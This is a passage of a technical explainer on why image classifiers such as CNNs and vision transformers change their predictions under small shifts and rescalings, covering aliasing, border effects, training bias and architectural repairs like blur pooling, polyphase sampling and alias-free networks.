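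$$\sum_x r(x-\delta) = \sum_x r(x)$$

Most networks apply a step called ReLU between convolutions, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU treats every position alike, so the response still moves with the picture after any number of convolutions and ReLUs. Azulay and Weiss conclude that a network with a stride of one throughout, followed by global averaging, is fully shift-invariant, even for pictures unlike any in its training set. Their argument ignores the picture's edges, where patterns enter and leave. They confirmed the result on CIFAR-10 with a small network that had no subsampling. One-pixel shifts never changed its classification, even on pictures embedded at sizes it had not trained on, and it was about as accurate as a version with subsampling. Without subsampling, pictures of normal size would require far too much computation.

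### What subsampling does

Zhang illustrates the problem with a row of eight numbers. Max-pooling, a common way to shrink a feature map, keeps the larger of each two neighbouring numbers, moving two positions at a time.

| | Original | Moved by one step |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| After max-pooling | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 |

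The input pattern is the same, but the average output has doubled. Zhang traces the change by splitting max-pooling into two operations. The first takes the larger number in every neighbouring pair without skipping any, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Shifting the input only shifts this row. The second keeps every other number, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1 if it starts at the first position and 1, 1, 1, 1 if it starts at the second, so all of the change comes from this skipping.

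A shift of two steps would have done no damage, because it moves the kept numbers by exactly one place. Each further halving doubles the smallest safe shift. After VGG's five halvings, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels in both directions, or one shift in 1,024, are certain to leave the output unchanged. For InceptionResNetV2, Azulay and Weiss give a figure of one in 3,600. Zhang compared the feature maps of a VGG network before and after every possible cyclic shift. The maps before the first subsampling moved exactly with the picture, while later maps did so only when the shift was a multiple of the safe distance for their layer.

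In *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, Lee, Yang and Wang (2020) found the same pattern in objects moving across a frame. They cut 200 objects, such as zebras and clocks, out of photographs, placed each at every possible position on a white background and compared the networks' representations. The similarity between representations rose and fell in a regular grid as the object moved pixel by pixel. Azulay and Weiss also trained separate classifiers on the intermediate layers of three networks. A one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time for classifiers trained on the early layers, and the rate grew with depth as the subsampling accumulated.

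### The sampling theorem and shiftable features

Signal processing has a precise rule for how much a signal can be thinned out. According to the sampling theorem, the samples determine the whole signal if there are at least two of them for every cycle of its fastest-varying component:

$$f_{\text{sampling}} \geq 2 f_{\max}$$

If a network keeps every s-th position, the sampling frequency is 1/s, so the finest pattern in the map must take at least 2s positions to repeat to avoid aliasing. For the last layer of VGG, s is 32, so the minimum is 64 pixels of the original picture. A response that marks the position of a dog's eye to within a few pixels varies much faster than this limit allows.

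When the condition fails, a fast component appears in the samples as a slower one. This is called aliasing, and it is why wheels can appear to spin backwards in films. In Zhang's example, the repeating row 0, 1, 1, 1 is the sum of its average, 0.75, a component that alternates between −0.25 and +0.25, and a slower component that averages to zero. Keeping every other number turns the alternating component into a constant, either −0.25 or +0.25 depending on the starting position, so the average becomes 0.5 or 1. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) derive the general effect in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*. When the picture moves, an aliased component moves by the wrong distance, and possibly in the opposite direction.

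Azulay and Weiss use the term "shiftable", adapted from work in the 1990s on image filters, for a feature that satisfies the theorem. A feature is shiftable if its response at every position, including the skipped ones, can be interpolated from the kept positions:

$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x - x_i)\, r(x_i)$$

Here the x_i are the kept positions and B is a fixed weighting function centred on each of them. Shiftable features give an invariant result when the network averages them over the kept positions alone, and the proof takes one line:

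$$\sum_x r(x) = \sum_x \sum_i B(x - x_i)\, r(x_i) = \sum_i r(x_i) \sum_x B(x - x_i) = K \sum_i r(x_i)$$

The inner sum K adds up the whole weighting function and has the same value wherever that function is centred, so the total over the kept positions equals the total over all positions divided by K. A shift does not change the total over all positions, so it can't change the total over the kept ones either.

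The individual kept values may still change. If Zhang blurs his row before skipping, by replacing each number with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, he gets 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original and 0.75 four times for the shifted copy. But both rows average 0.75, because the blur has removed the alternating component.

### Why blurring first is not enough

Given the proof, an obvious remedy is to blur before every subsampling step, but this works completely only if every later step is linear, meaning that it just adds and scales numbers. ReLU is not linear, and Azulay and Weiss give a small example of its effect. They start with a single 1 in a row of zeros, blur it with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keep every other number. They then apply a ReLU with a threshold of 5, so that only values above 5 remain.

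| Step | Signal | Its sum | Same signal moved by one step | Its sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Blurred | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 16 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 |
| Subsampled | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 |
| After ReLU | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 6 |

The sums are equal until the ReLU, which removes the first signal entirely and leaves only the peak of the second. (The usual ReLU would also subtract the threshold from the 6, making the final sums 0 and 1, which still differ.) Even an ideal filter, which removes exactly the frequencies the samples can't represent, doesn't solve the problem. With that filter, the subsampled signal has either a single peak of 1 or two values of about 0.64, depending on the shift. Any threshold between 0.64 and 1 keeps the single peak but removes both of the smaller values.

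A one-pixel shift of the picture becomes a shift of half a position after the network first halves the resolution of its grid, and a thirty-second of a position after the fifth halving. Deep layers therefore have to handle fractional shifts, which are harder than whole ones. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella, 2025) explains that ReLU is equivariant to whole-position shifts but not to fractional ones. ReLU's thresholding creates sharp edges, which contain high frequencies that the grid is already too coarse to represent.

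They found the same difference between whole-position and fractional shifts in some normalization layers, which rescale the numbers in a feature map to a standard range. Batch normalization, which older networks such as ResNet use, divides a whole map by one number, and its output moved correctly under both kinds of shift. The version in ConvNeXt divides each position by its own number. Its output moved correctly under whole-position shifts, but its error under fractional shifts was more than a thousand times that of batch normalization. That error was still small, about 0.002 on a scale where 0 is perfect, and one layer's error is not a measure of how often labels change.

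### Patches, position codes and attention

Vision transformers usually subsample only in the first step, when they cut the picture into patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, this is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of 16. If the picture shifts sideways by one pixel, every patch loses a column of pixels on one side and gains one on the other, so every token changes. Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues show in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023) that a one-dimensional picture can produce as many different sets of tokens as a patch has pixels, depending on the shift. In two dimensions, patches of 16 by 16 pixels give 256 possible sets.

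Some transformers, such as Swin, have additional grids. Swin restricts attention to windows of neighbouring tokens to save computation, so a shift that is not a multiple of the window size changes which tokens are grouped together. Swin also merges neighbouring tokens between stages, which is another subsampling step.

The position codes in a plain vision transformer also make its output depend on the picture's position. If the picture moves by exactly 16 pixels, the width of one patch, the patches keep their contents, but each one lands in the next place and receives a different code. The plain design is therefore not exactly invariant under any shift.

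Papers disagree about whether attention itself contributes. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) classes attention over all tokens as shift-equivariant, while Michaeli and Soudry remove the softmax from it because they find that it is not. They are considering different shifts. If the tokens only change places, attention computes the same outputs in new places, so a shift by a whole patch does no harm. A one-pixel shift alters the tokens themselves, and the softmax then causes trouble. Without it, the three tables in the attention formula could be multiplied in either order:

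$$(QK^{\top})V = Q(K^{\top}V)$$

The bracket on the right, KᵀV, sums products over all tokens. Michaeli and Soudry prove that shifting the image, even by a fraction of a token, leaves this sum unchanged as long as no earlier step has caused aliasing. Q shifts with the image, so the result does too. Softmax attention can't be regrouped this way because it applies the softmax to QKᵀ before multiplying by V.

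For cyclic shifts by whole pixels, however, the softmax causes no inconsistency once the fixed grids and position codes are corrected. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues kept the softmax in four transformers, including Swin, but replaced the fixed grids with ones that move with the picture's content and adjusted the position codes to match. The modified models reached 100% consistency under such shifts. For half-pixel shifts, the softmax matters as well.

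Position codes can also leave traces in the final features. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO Saw*, used a linear formula to predict each patch's coordinates from its features, on microscope images that look much the same everywhere. The formula explained 86% of the variation in position for the small version of DINOv2 and 97% for its successor, DINOv3. It explained only 12% for CLIP, which learns from captions, and 7% for an ordinary transformer trained on ImageNet labels. The DINOv3 result is surprising because that model's position codes express only the distances between tokens, not their absolute positions. These traces vary smoothly across the picture, so a one-pixel shift barely alters them. They are a more plausible explanation for differences between distant parts of the frame than for one-pixel flips.

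### Picture borders

The proof for networks without subsampling assumed that nothing enters or leaves the picture. When a camera shifts, a new column of pixels enters, and no design can make a network ignore it in every case, since it might contain something relevant. Convolutions also need values for the pixels beyond the border, and most networks use zeros. As a result, a filter five positions wide processes an outermost pixel in only three of its positions and an interior pixel in all five.

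Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, show that networks can use this difference to detect where things are. They placed identical image patches in the top left or bottom right of a larger picture, and a network with a single convolutional layer learned to tell the two locations apart perfectly. An invariant network could have done no better than chance. When they surrounded the pictures with increasingly wide black borders, ResNet-18, a small residual network, could still tell the locations apart 128 pixels from the edge, which is farther from an edge than any pixel in a standard 224-pixel picture. If the software instead pads with pixels from the opposite side, it treats every pixel equally.

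Such border effects may also explain why Lee and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell with 99% accuracy, from the last layer of ResNet-50, whether an object was in the left or right half of the frame. The network had averaged over all positions before that layer. Blurring before subsampling largely suppressed the fine grid pattern but left the information about location almost intact.

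The best estimate of how much borders contribute to one-pixel flips comes from AFC, a version of ConvNeXt redesigned so that cyclic shifts cannot change its output. Shifman and Weiss tested it with crop shifts, so any remaining flips had to come from the edges of the image. At least one neighbouring shift changed the label for 2.7% of pictures, compared with 10.2% for the ordinary tiny ConvNeXt. Random one-pixel shifts changed the label for 1.0% and 3.9%, respectively. For AFC, the most similar photograph also changed for about 10% of pictures under at least one neighbouring shift. Shifman and Weiss give this figure as 11% in their summary, where readers could mistake it for the rate of changed labels.

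About a quarter of the label flips therefore remained in AFC, a network with no internal sensitivity to cyclic shifts. That is a rough estimate, because AFC was also about three points less accurate than the tiny ConvNeXt and differs from it in other ways. But it suggests that most one-pixel flips in ordinary convolutional networks come from aliasing inside the network rather than from the new pixels.

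### What random crops teach

Aliasing explains why the output can change, but not why training doesn't correct it. With random cropping, a photograph and its one-pixel shift are equally likely to appear in training, so a network could learn smooth filters that satisfy the sampling theorem. Azulay and Weiss argue that nothing in training requires this, because the network only has to correctly classify shifted versions of the training pictures, and it can do that without becoming invariant to shifts of other pictures.

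How much invariance a network learns from its training pictures depends on how varied they are, and the objects in ImageNet's pictures vary little in position and size. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes of the dogs in the "Tibetan terrier" class by hand and found that nearly every picture was a centred close-up of the face. Statistical tests on the other classes also showed strong biases in the position and size of objects. A network can therefore fit the training set while being invariant only within a narrow range of positions and sizes.

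To test this explanation, they scored how typical each of 1,000 validation photographs was. The score was the photograph's average similarity to its ten closest matches in the training set, according to ResNet50's last internal representation. A close-up of a dog's face scores higher than the same dog at a distance among other objects. When they shifted the crop by one pixel, the flip rate was near zero for the most typical photographs and approached 0.3 for the least typical. The mean absolute change in probability followed the same pattern.

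This test used only ordinary crops, prepared as in training, so the black canvas of the earlier experiments cannot have caused the flips. Three different networks had similar flip rates at each level of typicality, although the similarity scores came from only one of them. This fits the idea that all three learned the same bias from the same photographs.

Predictions flipped more often as the embedded pictures shrank, which also supports this explanation. Azulay and Weiss had predicted this increase because the networks had not been trained on objects that small. The standard cropping procedure can only enlarge a photograph's contents relative to the full frame, so objects in a 100-pixel picture appear at less than half the smallest size possible in training.

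Azulay and Weiss could not assign typicality at random, however, so other properties of the pictures may be responsible for the flips. Atypical photographs are usually harder to classify, and the network's scores for its top two classes are closer together, so a smaller disturbance can swap them. Azulay and Weiss found that a network's confidence also predicts flips, though apparently less well than typicality does. Their test shows convincingly which pictures are at risk, but it doesn't settle whether the network failed to learn invariance for them or just has a smaller margin for the same error.

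### Rescaling

Enlarging a picture by one pixel shifts each region by a different small amount. If a 100-pixel picture grows to 101 pixels with one corner fixed, details near that corner barely move, while details at the far side move by about a pixel. The total of a feature that isn't shiftable can therefore change in each region.

Larger changes of size cause another problem, because convolution has no built-in way to handle them. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, found that the usual preparation makes objects smaller in testing than in training. A random training region may cover as little as 8% of the photograph's area, so stretching it to 224 pixels usually magnifies objects more than the resizing to 256 pixels does in testing. If σ is the side of the training region as a fraction of the photograph's side, the same object has the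 relative size

$$\frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}} = \sigma \cdot \frac{256}{224}$$

For a square photograph, σ ranges from about 0.28 to 1, so at test time an object can appear as small as a third of its size in training. The ratio of test size to training size averages about 0.80 over the random regions. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) reports that other settings typically produce the same mismatch to different degrees.

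Because of this mismatch, a classifier can be more accurate at a higher resolution than the one it was trained on. Touvron and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 224-pixel crops and then tested it at other resolutions, keeping the same part of each photograph in view. Accuracy was 77.0% at 224 pixels but 78.4% at 288, where objects appeared about as large as they had in training. It was 76.6% at 448 pixels and only 65.4% at 128. Apart from the mismatch, part of the loss at low resolution occurs because the final average covers fewer positions and produces values outside the range on which the last layer was trained.

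None of this can explain why the output changes when a 100-pixel picture is enlarged by one pixel, or 1%. The size mismatch explains why the network was trained less on some sizes than others, and aliasing explains how such a small enlargement can change the output.

Resizing software can introduce aliasing before the network runs, because shrinking a photograph from several thousand pixels to 256 is subsampling. Pillow, a widely used Python library, averages over a wider area the more it shrinks a picture. The usual bilinear method in OpenCV, another popular library, reads only the four nearest pixels for each output pixel, so fine textures can turn into spurious patterns. An engineer who switches libraries between training and deployment can therefore slightly change the network's input even when the photograph is the same. This may partly explain why the Keras and PyTorch copies of ResNet50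 had such different flip rates, but Azulay and Weiss did not separate the effects of resizing and training.

### How much each cause explains

Flips inside the network require subsampling, as the network without it shows. Training largely determines how often they happen. The broadest evidence on training comes from Gruver and colleagues, who measured the Lie derivative of 410 image classifiers. This is the rate at which a network's output changes as the picture starts to move, and it is zero for a perfectly invariant network. More accurate networks had smaller Lie derivatives, and at equal accuracy transformers were no worse than convolutional networks, despite their patches and position codes.

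Gruver and colleagues also found that blurring before subsampling reduced the error in ResNet-50, but that larger models, larger datasets and better training recipes could reduce it further. One of the recipes blended pictures together and pasted pieces of one into another, which has no obvious connection with shifts. Aliasing still matters, though. When they broke the error down by layer, much of it in convolutional networks came from subsampling and from steps such as ReLU. In transformers, the largest share came from cutting the picture into patches, and the rest was spread over the other nonlinear layers. Training seems to make networks' answers depend less on these errors.

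The tolerance to shifts that a network learns in training is least reliable on unfamiliar pictures. The error from shifts was larger on ImageNet's test pictures than on its training pictures, and larger still on microscope slides of tissue and photographs of the retina. This tolerance fell by about the same amount in transformers and convolutional networks. An engineer who measures how often shifts change the label on ordinary photographs is therefore likely to underestimate the rate for a camera whose pictures look different.

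## Repairs and what they guarantee

Engineers can build networks whose answers provably stay the same under every cyclic shift. No repair has such a proof for crop shifts, the kind a camera produces. The closest guarantee is a lower limit on how often the answer stays the same. In practice, some repairs still prevent most of the changes in answer caused by one-pixel shifts. The added computation ranges from a slightly slower layer to seven times the training time.

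### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang inserts a blur between the two operations that make up max-pooling, so the network smooths the maximums before it skips any positions. Similarly, a convolution with a stride of two becomes a layer that convolves at every position, applies the ReLU, blurs and then subsamples. Zhang tried three sets of blur weights, (1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 4, 6, 4, 1), each applied along both rows and columns.

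On ImageNet with shifted crops, these filters raised ResNet50's consistency by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6. The filters also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, despite a common worry that blurring would throw away useful detail.

The main drawback is that a layer convolving at every position needs four times as much computation as one with a stride of two. Zhang therefore left the first convolution of ResNet50 unchanged, because it runs on the full-size image. The repaired network still subsamples there without blurring.

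Blurring does not guarantee stable labels, because a later ReLU can bring back the high frequencies that the blur removed. Azulay and Weiss tested networks with Zhang's strongest filter and found that a one-pixel shift of a small picture on a black canvas still changed the label about 15% of the time. On ordinary crops, the flip rate was close to zero for typical photographs but about 20% for the least typical, compared with nearly 30% without the blur. The remaining flips are therefore still concentrated among the least typical photographs, which can't be seen from a small gain in average consistency.

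### Choosing the grid by its content

Ordinary subsampling always keeps the same positions, whatever they contain. Adaptive polyphase sampling, which Chaman and Dokmanić introduced in 2021, chooses the positions by their content instead. Gabot, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks*, set out the method for a row z and a stride of two. The row splits into two grids, one starting at the first position and one at the second, and the layer keeps the grid with the larger norm, a measure of its overall size:

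$$z_k[n] = z[2n+k], \qquad k^{*} = \arg\max_{k \in \{0,1\}} \lVert z_k \rVert$$

An invented row of six numbers shows the effect of both kinds of shift. The norm here is the square root of the sum of squares, so comparing the sums of squares is enough.

| | Original | Cyclic shift by one | Crop shift by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature row | 2, 3, 5, 3, 0, 3 | 3, 5, 3, 0, 3, 2 | 3, 5, 3, 0, 3, 0 |
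| Grid from first position (sum of squares) | 2, 5, 0 (29) | 3, 3, 3 (27) | 3, 3, 3 (27) |
| Grid from second position (sum of squares) | 3, 3, 3 (27) | 5, 0, 2 (29) | 5, 0, 0 (25) |
| Grid kept | 2, 5, 0 | 5, 0, 2 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Average | 2.33 | 2.33 | 3 |

A cyclic shift by one position swaps the two grids and may rotate the numbers within one of them. The norm ignores order, so the layer keeps the same numbers. These numbers move by whole places at most, so the next convolution and subsampling step can handle them in the same way, and the average at the end of the network does not change. The guarantee is exact for cyclic shifts by whole pixels, unless the two grids have equal norms. It does not cover half-pixel shifts, which replace every number with a value between the old ones, so neither original grid reappears.

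Gabot and colleagues also describe a later version in which a small network without subsampling scores the grids. That network trains along with the rest of the classifier, and the guarantee holds for the same reason.

In *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026) describe a sampling layer that finds the largest value in the feature map and centres a fixed family of smooth, wave-like functions on it. The layer measures how strongly the map matches each function and builds a smaller map from those measurements. Under a cyclic shift, the largest value and the functions move with the picture, so the measurements stay the same.

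On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 with ordinary pooling had a consistency of 90.9% and an accuracy of 92.0%. With blurring, these were 98.1% and 94.3%. Adaptive polyphase sampling and the 2026 method both had 100% consistency, with accuracies of 94.5% and 95.5% respectively. The 2026 method's accuracy lead over polyphase sampling was smaller in two other networks and absent in the fourth. Singh and colleagues used images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, and their proof covers only cyclic shifts by whole pixels. If a crop shift brings a bright detail in at the border, that detail could become the new largest value and move the centre of every function.

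On such small pictures, the blurring layer took about one and a half times as long as plain max-pooling, and the two exact methods took about ten times as long. Pooling is only a small part of a network's computation, so the whole network slows down by much less.

Perfect consistency does not guarantee correct answers. In one of their tests, they turned the CIFAR-10 pictures upside down, an orientation the networks had not seen in training. Both exact methods still had a consistency of 100%, but accuracy fell below 50%, so the networks gave the same wrong answer at every position for more than half the pictures.

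### Removing aliasing from every layer

Half-pixel shifts require a more thorough repair, because aliasing arises in the nonlinear steps as well as in subsampling. The alias-free convolutional network (AFC) of Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) addresses both. Before each subsampling step, it removes every frequency that the coarser grid cannot represent. At each nonlinear step, it interpolates the feature map onto a finer grid, applies the nonlinear function, filters out the new high frequencies and returns to the original grid.

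Exact shift invariance requires the activation function to be a polynomial. Squaring a signal at most doubles its highest frequency, so a fine enough grid can hold the result without aliasing. ReLU and the smoother GELU create frequencies without an upper limit, so some aliasing remains however fine the grid is. With polynomial activations throughout, the network is invariant to cyclic shifts by any distance, including fractions of a pixel, provided that ideal interpolation produces the fractional shifts.

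Michaeli and Soudry applied the method to a transformer in 2025. They started from XCiT, whose attention already has the regrouped form that fractional shifts leave intact. XCiT turns pixels into tokens through several small convolutional steps instead of cutting the image into patches all at once, and they filtered each step to prevent aliasing. They also removed the position codes and changed the normalization so that one number rescales a whole layer. The table compares this alias-free version with the original XCiT and with a version that uses adaptive polyphase sampling. All shifts are cyclic, and the worst case is taken over 169 positions.

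| Model | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Worst-case accuracy, whole pixels | Worst-case accuracy, half pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| with polyphase sampling | 68.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| alias-free | 70.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
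| with polyphase sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

The half-pixel test overstates how well polyphase sampling handles fractional shifts. A network with polyphase sampling gives the same result for any two half-pixel shifts that differ by whole pixels, so the 169 positions contain only four distinct cases. Michaeli and Soudry expect the network's accuracy to fall further under arbitrary fractional shifts.

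The alias-free transformer has no exact guarantee because Michaeli and Soudry kept GELU. When they replaced it with polynomials in the Nano version, half-pixel consistency rose to 99.6%, but accuracy dropped from 70.4% to 65.8%. Most of that drop came from the first stage, which turns pixels into tokens. They chose to keep the accuracy and accept a network that is almost always consistent.

Training time is the larger obstacle. On the same eight graphics processors, XCiT-Small took 69 hours to train, the polyphase version 98 and the alias-free version 487. Michaeli and Soudry attribute the increase mainly to converting to and from the frequency domain, which current processors do inefficiently.

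They also tested crop shifts of up to six pixels and small fractional shifts without wrap-around. The alias-free transformer had higher worst-case accuracy than XCiT, the polyphase version, CvT-13, Swin-T and ViT-Base, although its design targets neither kind of shift. AFC shows a similar benefit. Shifman and Weiss searched all crop shifts of up to nine pixels and found at least one that changed the label for 12.3% of pictures with AFC, compared with 24.8% with the ordinary tiny ConvNeXt. How much AFC reduces accuracy is less clear. On their sample of 1,000 photographs, AFC scored 74.9% and the tiny ConvNeXt 78.3%, but AFC's developers reported 82.1% for it on the full validation set.

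### Why the guarantee stops at the edge of the frame

A cyclic shift rearranges the pixels of a picture, whereas a turning camera replaces some of them. Write the new frame as the cyclically shifted picture plus a correction e, which is zero everywhere except in the strip that has just come into view. If f is perfectly invariant to cyclic shifts, then

$$f(T_\Delta x + e) = f\big(T_\Delta(x + T_{-\Delta}e)\big) = f(x + T_{-\Delta}e)$$

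For such a network, turning the camera by one pixel therefore has the same effect as holding it still and changing one column of the picture. The invariance proof does not cover how the output responds to that change. The response is usually small, since the column is only 1 of 224, but a network has no built-in limit on the size of the response.

Some of the repairs can increase the effect of a change at the border. The alias-free transformer pads each border with pixels from the opposite side, so filters at both edges of the frame process the new column. Polyphase sampling can also switch grids, as the last column of the table of invented numbers shows. There a 2 leaves the row and a 0 enters, which gives the other grid the larger norm. The layer switches to that grid, replacing every number it keeps, and the average it passes on rises from 2.33 to 3 even though the row's total falls.

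Even ignoring effects at the border, turning a camera shifts some parts of the picture slightly more than others. With a lens that covers 60 degrees, a turn that moves the centre of the picture by one pixel moves the left and right edges by about 1.3 pixels. The proofs for whole-pixel and fractional shifts don't cover shifts that vary across the frame.

### Selecting the crop

Shifman and Weiss's three-step method, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, changes which part of the photograph the network receives without changing the network.

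1. Score every possible crop of a chosen size with a fixed function of its pixels.
2. Discard crops at the edge of the range and crops that do not score higher than all eight of their neighbours.
3. Pass the highest-scoring crop that remains to the classifier.

If the camera moves slightly, most of the same crops are still available, though at different coordinates. Their pixels are the same, so their scores are too, and the same crop is usually chosen. The scoring function does not need to find the object. One version multiplies the crop by a fixed grid of random numbers, adds up the products and keeps the remainder after a division, which scrambles the scores. The other uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to blobs that stand out from their surroundings.

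The guarantee comes from counting crops. Suppose the photograph is n pixels wide and the crop k pixels wide, which leaves m = n − k + 1 possible positions along each side. If the camera may shift by up to Δ pixels in any direction, the crops visible in at least one of the shifted photographs cover m + 2Δ positions per side. Those visible in all of them cover m − 2Δ. Whenever the highest-scoring crop of the larger set lies in the smaller one, it wins in every photograph and the classifier receives identical input. If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere, the probability that the answer stays the same under every allowed shift is at least

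$$\left(\frac{m-2\Delta}{m+2\Delta}\right)^2$$

With a 224-pixel photograph and a 140-pixel crop, m is 85, and the lower limit is (83/87)², or 91%, for one-pixel shifts but only 42% for nine-pixel shifts. The true figures are higher, because a good classifier often gives the same answer for two different crops. The limit applies to a share of pictures and does not guarantee the result for any particular picture. It also assumes that the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere, which is closer to true for the scrambled scores than for the smooth filter.

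The measured results for the random version show the method's drawbacks. The flip columns give the share of photographs whose label changed under at least one allowed crop shift.

| Classifier | Accuracy, before → after | Flips, up to 1 pixel, before → after | Flips, up to 9 pixels, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, tiny | 78.3% → 73.3% | 10.2% → 2.3% | 24.8% → 17.4% |
| ConvNeXt, large | 83.5% → 78.1% | 5.7% → 1.7% | 14.4% → 13.8% |
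| OpenCLIP | 69.3% → 67.8% | 14.6% → 2.1% | 34.8% → 16.3% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% → 82.7% | 6.6% → 1.3% | 15.8% → 10.1% |

The method lowered the accuracy of both ConvNeXt networks by five points or more, though Shifman and Weiss say in their summary that it lowers accuracy by about one point. Their figure is roughly right for DINOv2. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the large ConvNeXt lost 5.4 points of accuracy and its flip rate hardly changed.

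AFC can be compared with crop selection more fairly than the table suggests, because AFC is a modified tiny ConvNeXt. Crop selection on the ordinary tiny ConvNeXt gave slightly fewer flips than AFC at one pixel (2.3% against 2.7%) but more at nine (17.4% against 12.3%), and it was less accurate on the same photographs. However, crop selection needs no retraining and works with any classifier.

A larger crop improves accuracy but weakens the guarantee. A 140-pixel crop contains only 39% of a 224-pixel photograph. Shifman and Weiss expect no loss of accuracy if the method picks a 224-pixel crop from the usual 256-pixel photograph, but the guaranteed share for one-pixel shifts would then be (31/35)², or 78%. DINOv2 already keeps the same label for 93% of photographs without any repair. An engineer can avoid this trade-off by fitting a camera that records a much wider frame than the classifier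 needs, which raises the guaranteed share without shrinking the crop.

The method also has an exact version for cyclic shifts, which adds crops that wrap around the edges. A whole-pixel cyclic shift leaves the set of crops unchanged, so the method always selects the same crop. DINOv2 scored 83.9% with this version and 84.1% without it. Neither version covers fractional shifts.

### More varied training pictures

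Azulay and Weiss found no sign that augmentation taught networks invariance in general. They were testing the simplest form of the competing view, that networks will learn invariance from enough varied training pictures and need no special design. On CIFAR-10, they trained one ResNet50 without augmentation, one on pictures shrunk and moved around on a black background, and one on pictures enlarged and cropped. Each kind of augmentation reduced flips mainly for pictures altered in the same way as in training.

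Augmentation can therefore work well when the engineer knows in advance what will vary. Engstrom and colleagues had already found that training on small, shifted pictures with black surroundings makes networks' predictions more stable on such pictures. But augmentation gives no guarantee, and it leaves out any variation nobody thought to include, which is also the difficulty in listing hazards.

Larger training sets help some models more than others. OpenCLIP, trained on two billion pictures, changed its label about as often as ResNet50, though the comparison is rough because the two networks choose labels in different ways. DINOv2 changed its label less than half as often as either. Scale has reduced label changes in the best models, but DINOv2's unstable nearest neighbours show that it has not brought the invariance that advocates of scale hoped for.

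### Built-in symmetry and new test sets

A network whose answer doesn't change when an image shifts might also do better on newly collected photographs, because it would not have to learn from examples that position is irrelevant. The most direct evidence is about rotations rather than shifts. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) built symmetry under quarter-turn rotations into a small ConvNeXt. The network applies each filter in four orientations, so turning the picture by 90 degrees only reorders its internal outputs. Quarter turns need no interpolation because they move every pixel exactly onto another pixel's position.

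They trained this network and an ordinary ConvNeXt from scratch on nine collections of between 3,300 and 262,000 pictures. The symmetric network was more accurate on all nine, by 10.3 points on average. Its advantage shrank by nearly ten points for each tenfold increase in training pictures, and their fitted line reaches zero at about 267,000. When both networks first trained on ImageNet, the ordinary one was more accurate by 2.8 points. Built-in symmetry thus appears to make up for a shortage of data. Augmenting the ordinary network's training with random quarter turns, to teach it the same symmetry, lowered its accuracy by 7.7 points.

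The result may not carry over to shifts. Hölzl and colleagues describe ConvNeXt as strictly equivariant to shifts, but it subsamples, and its predicted label often changes when the crop moves. Their comparison therefore does not test the effect of removing that weakness. Michaeli and Soudry come closer to testing it. Trained from scratch on the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-100, their alias-free XCiT-Small scored 83.4%, compared with 85.3% for the original. With training on ImageNet first, the alias-free version was 0.2 points ahead. Exact or nearly exact shift invariance brought no gain like the one from rotation, probably because ordinary networks already handle most shifts well.

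Hölzl and colleagues also tried their networks on test pictures from other sources. After training from scratch on a collection of pet photographs, the symmetric network led by 15.2 points on validation pictures from that collection and by 15.3 points on a separate collection of dogs. Its lead was 1.8 points on validation tissue slides and 2.3 points on slides from other hospital sources. For scenes, it was 2.7 points on validation pictures and 1.5 points on a second collection. The symmetric network was thus more accurate by similar margins on old and new pictures, so both networks lost similar amounts of accuracy when the pictures changed.

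On ImageNet-V2, a test set that later researchers collected by following ImageNet's original procedure, the ordinary ConvNeXt scored 4.5 points higher than the symmetric network. Part of that gap may be due to size, since the ordinary network has 50 million parameters and the symmetric one has about 8 million.

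## ImageNet-V2: accuracy on a test set rebuilt by the same recipe

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built ImageNet-V2 to test whether published accuracies would hold on new pictures. Engineers had been tuning networks against the same 50,000 validation photographs for years, so a high score might have reflected a fit to those particular photographs. The team also rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set as CIFAR-10.1. Every network they tested scored lower on the new pictures. Later researchers traced much of the ImageNet drop to how the team had matched new photographs to old ones, and to photographs with more than one correct label. Nobody has traced it to lighting, focus or camera position.

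### Rebuilding the two test sets

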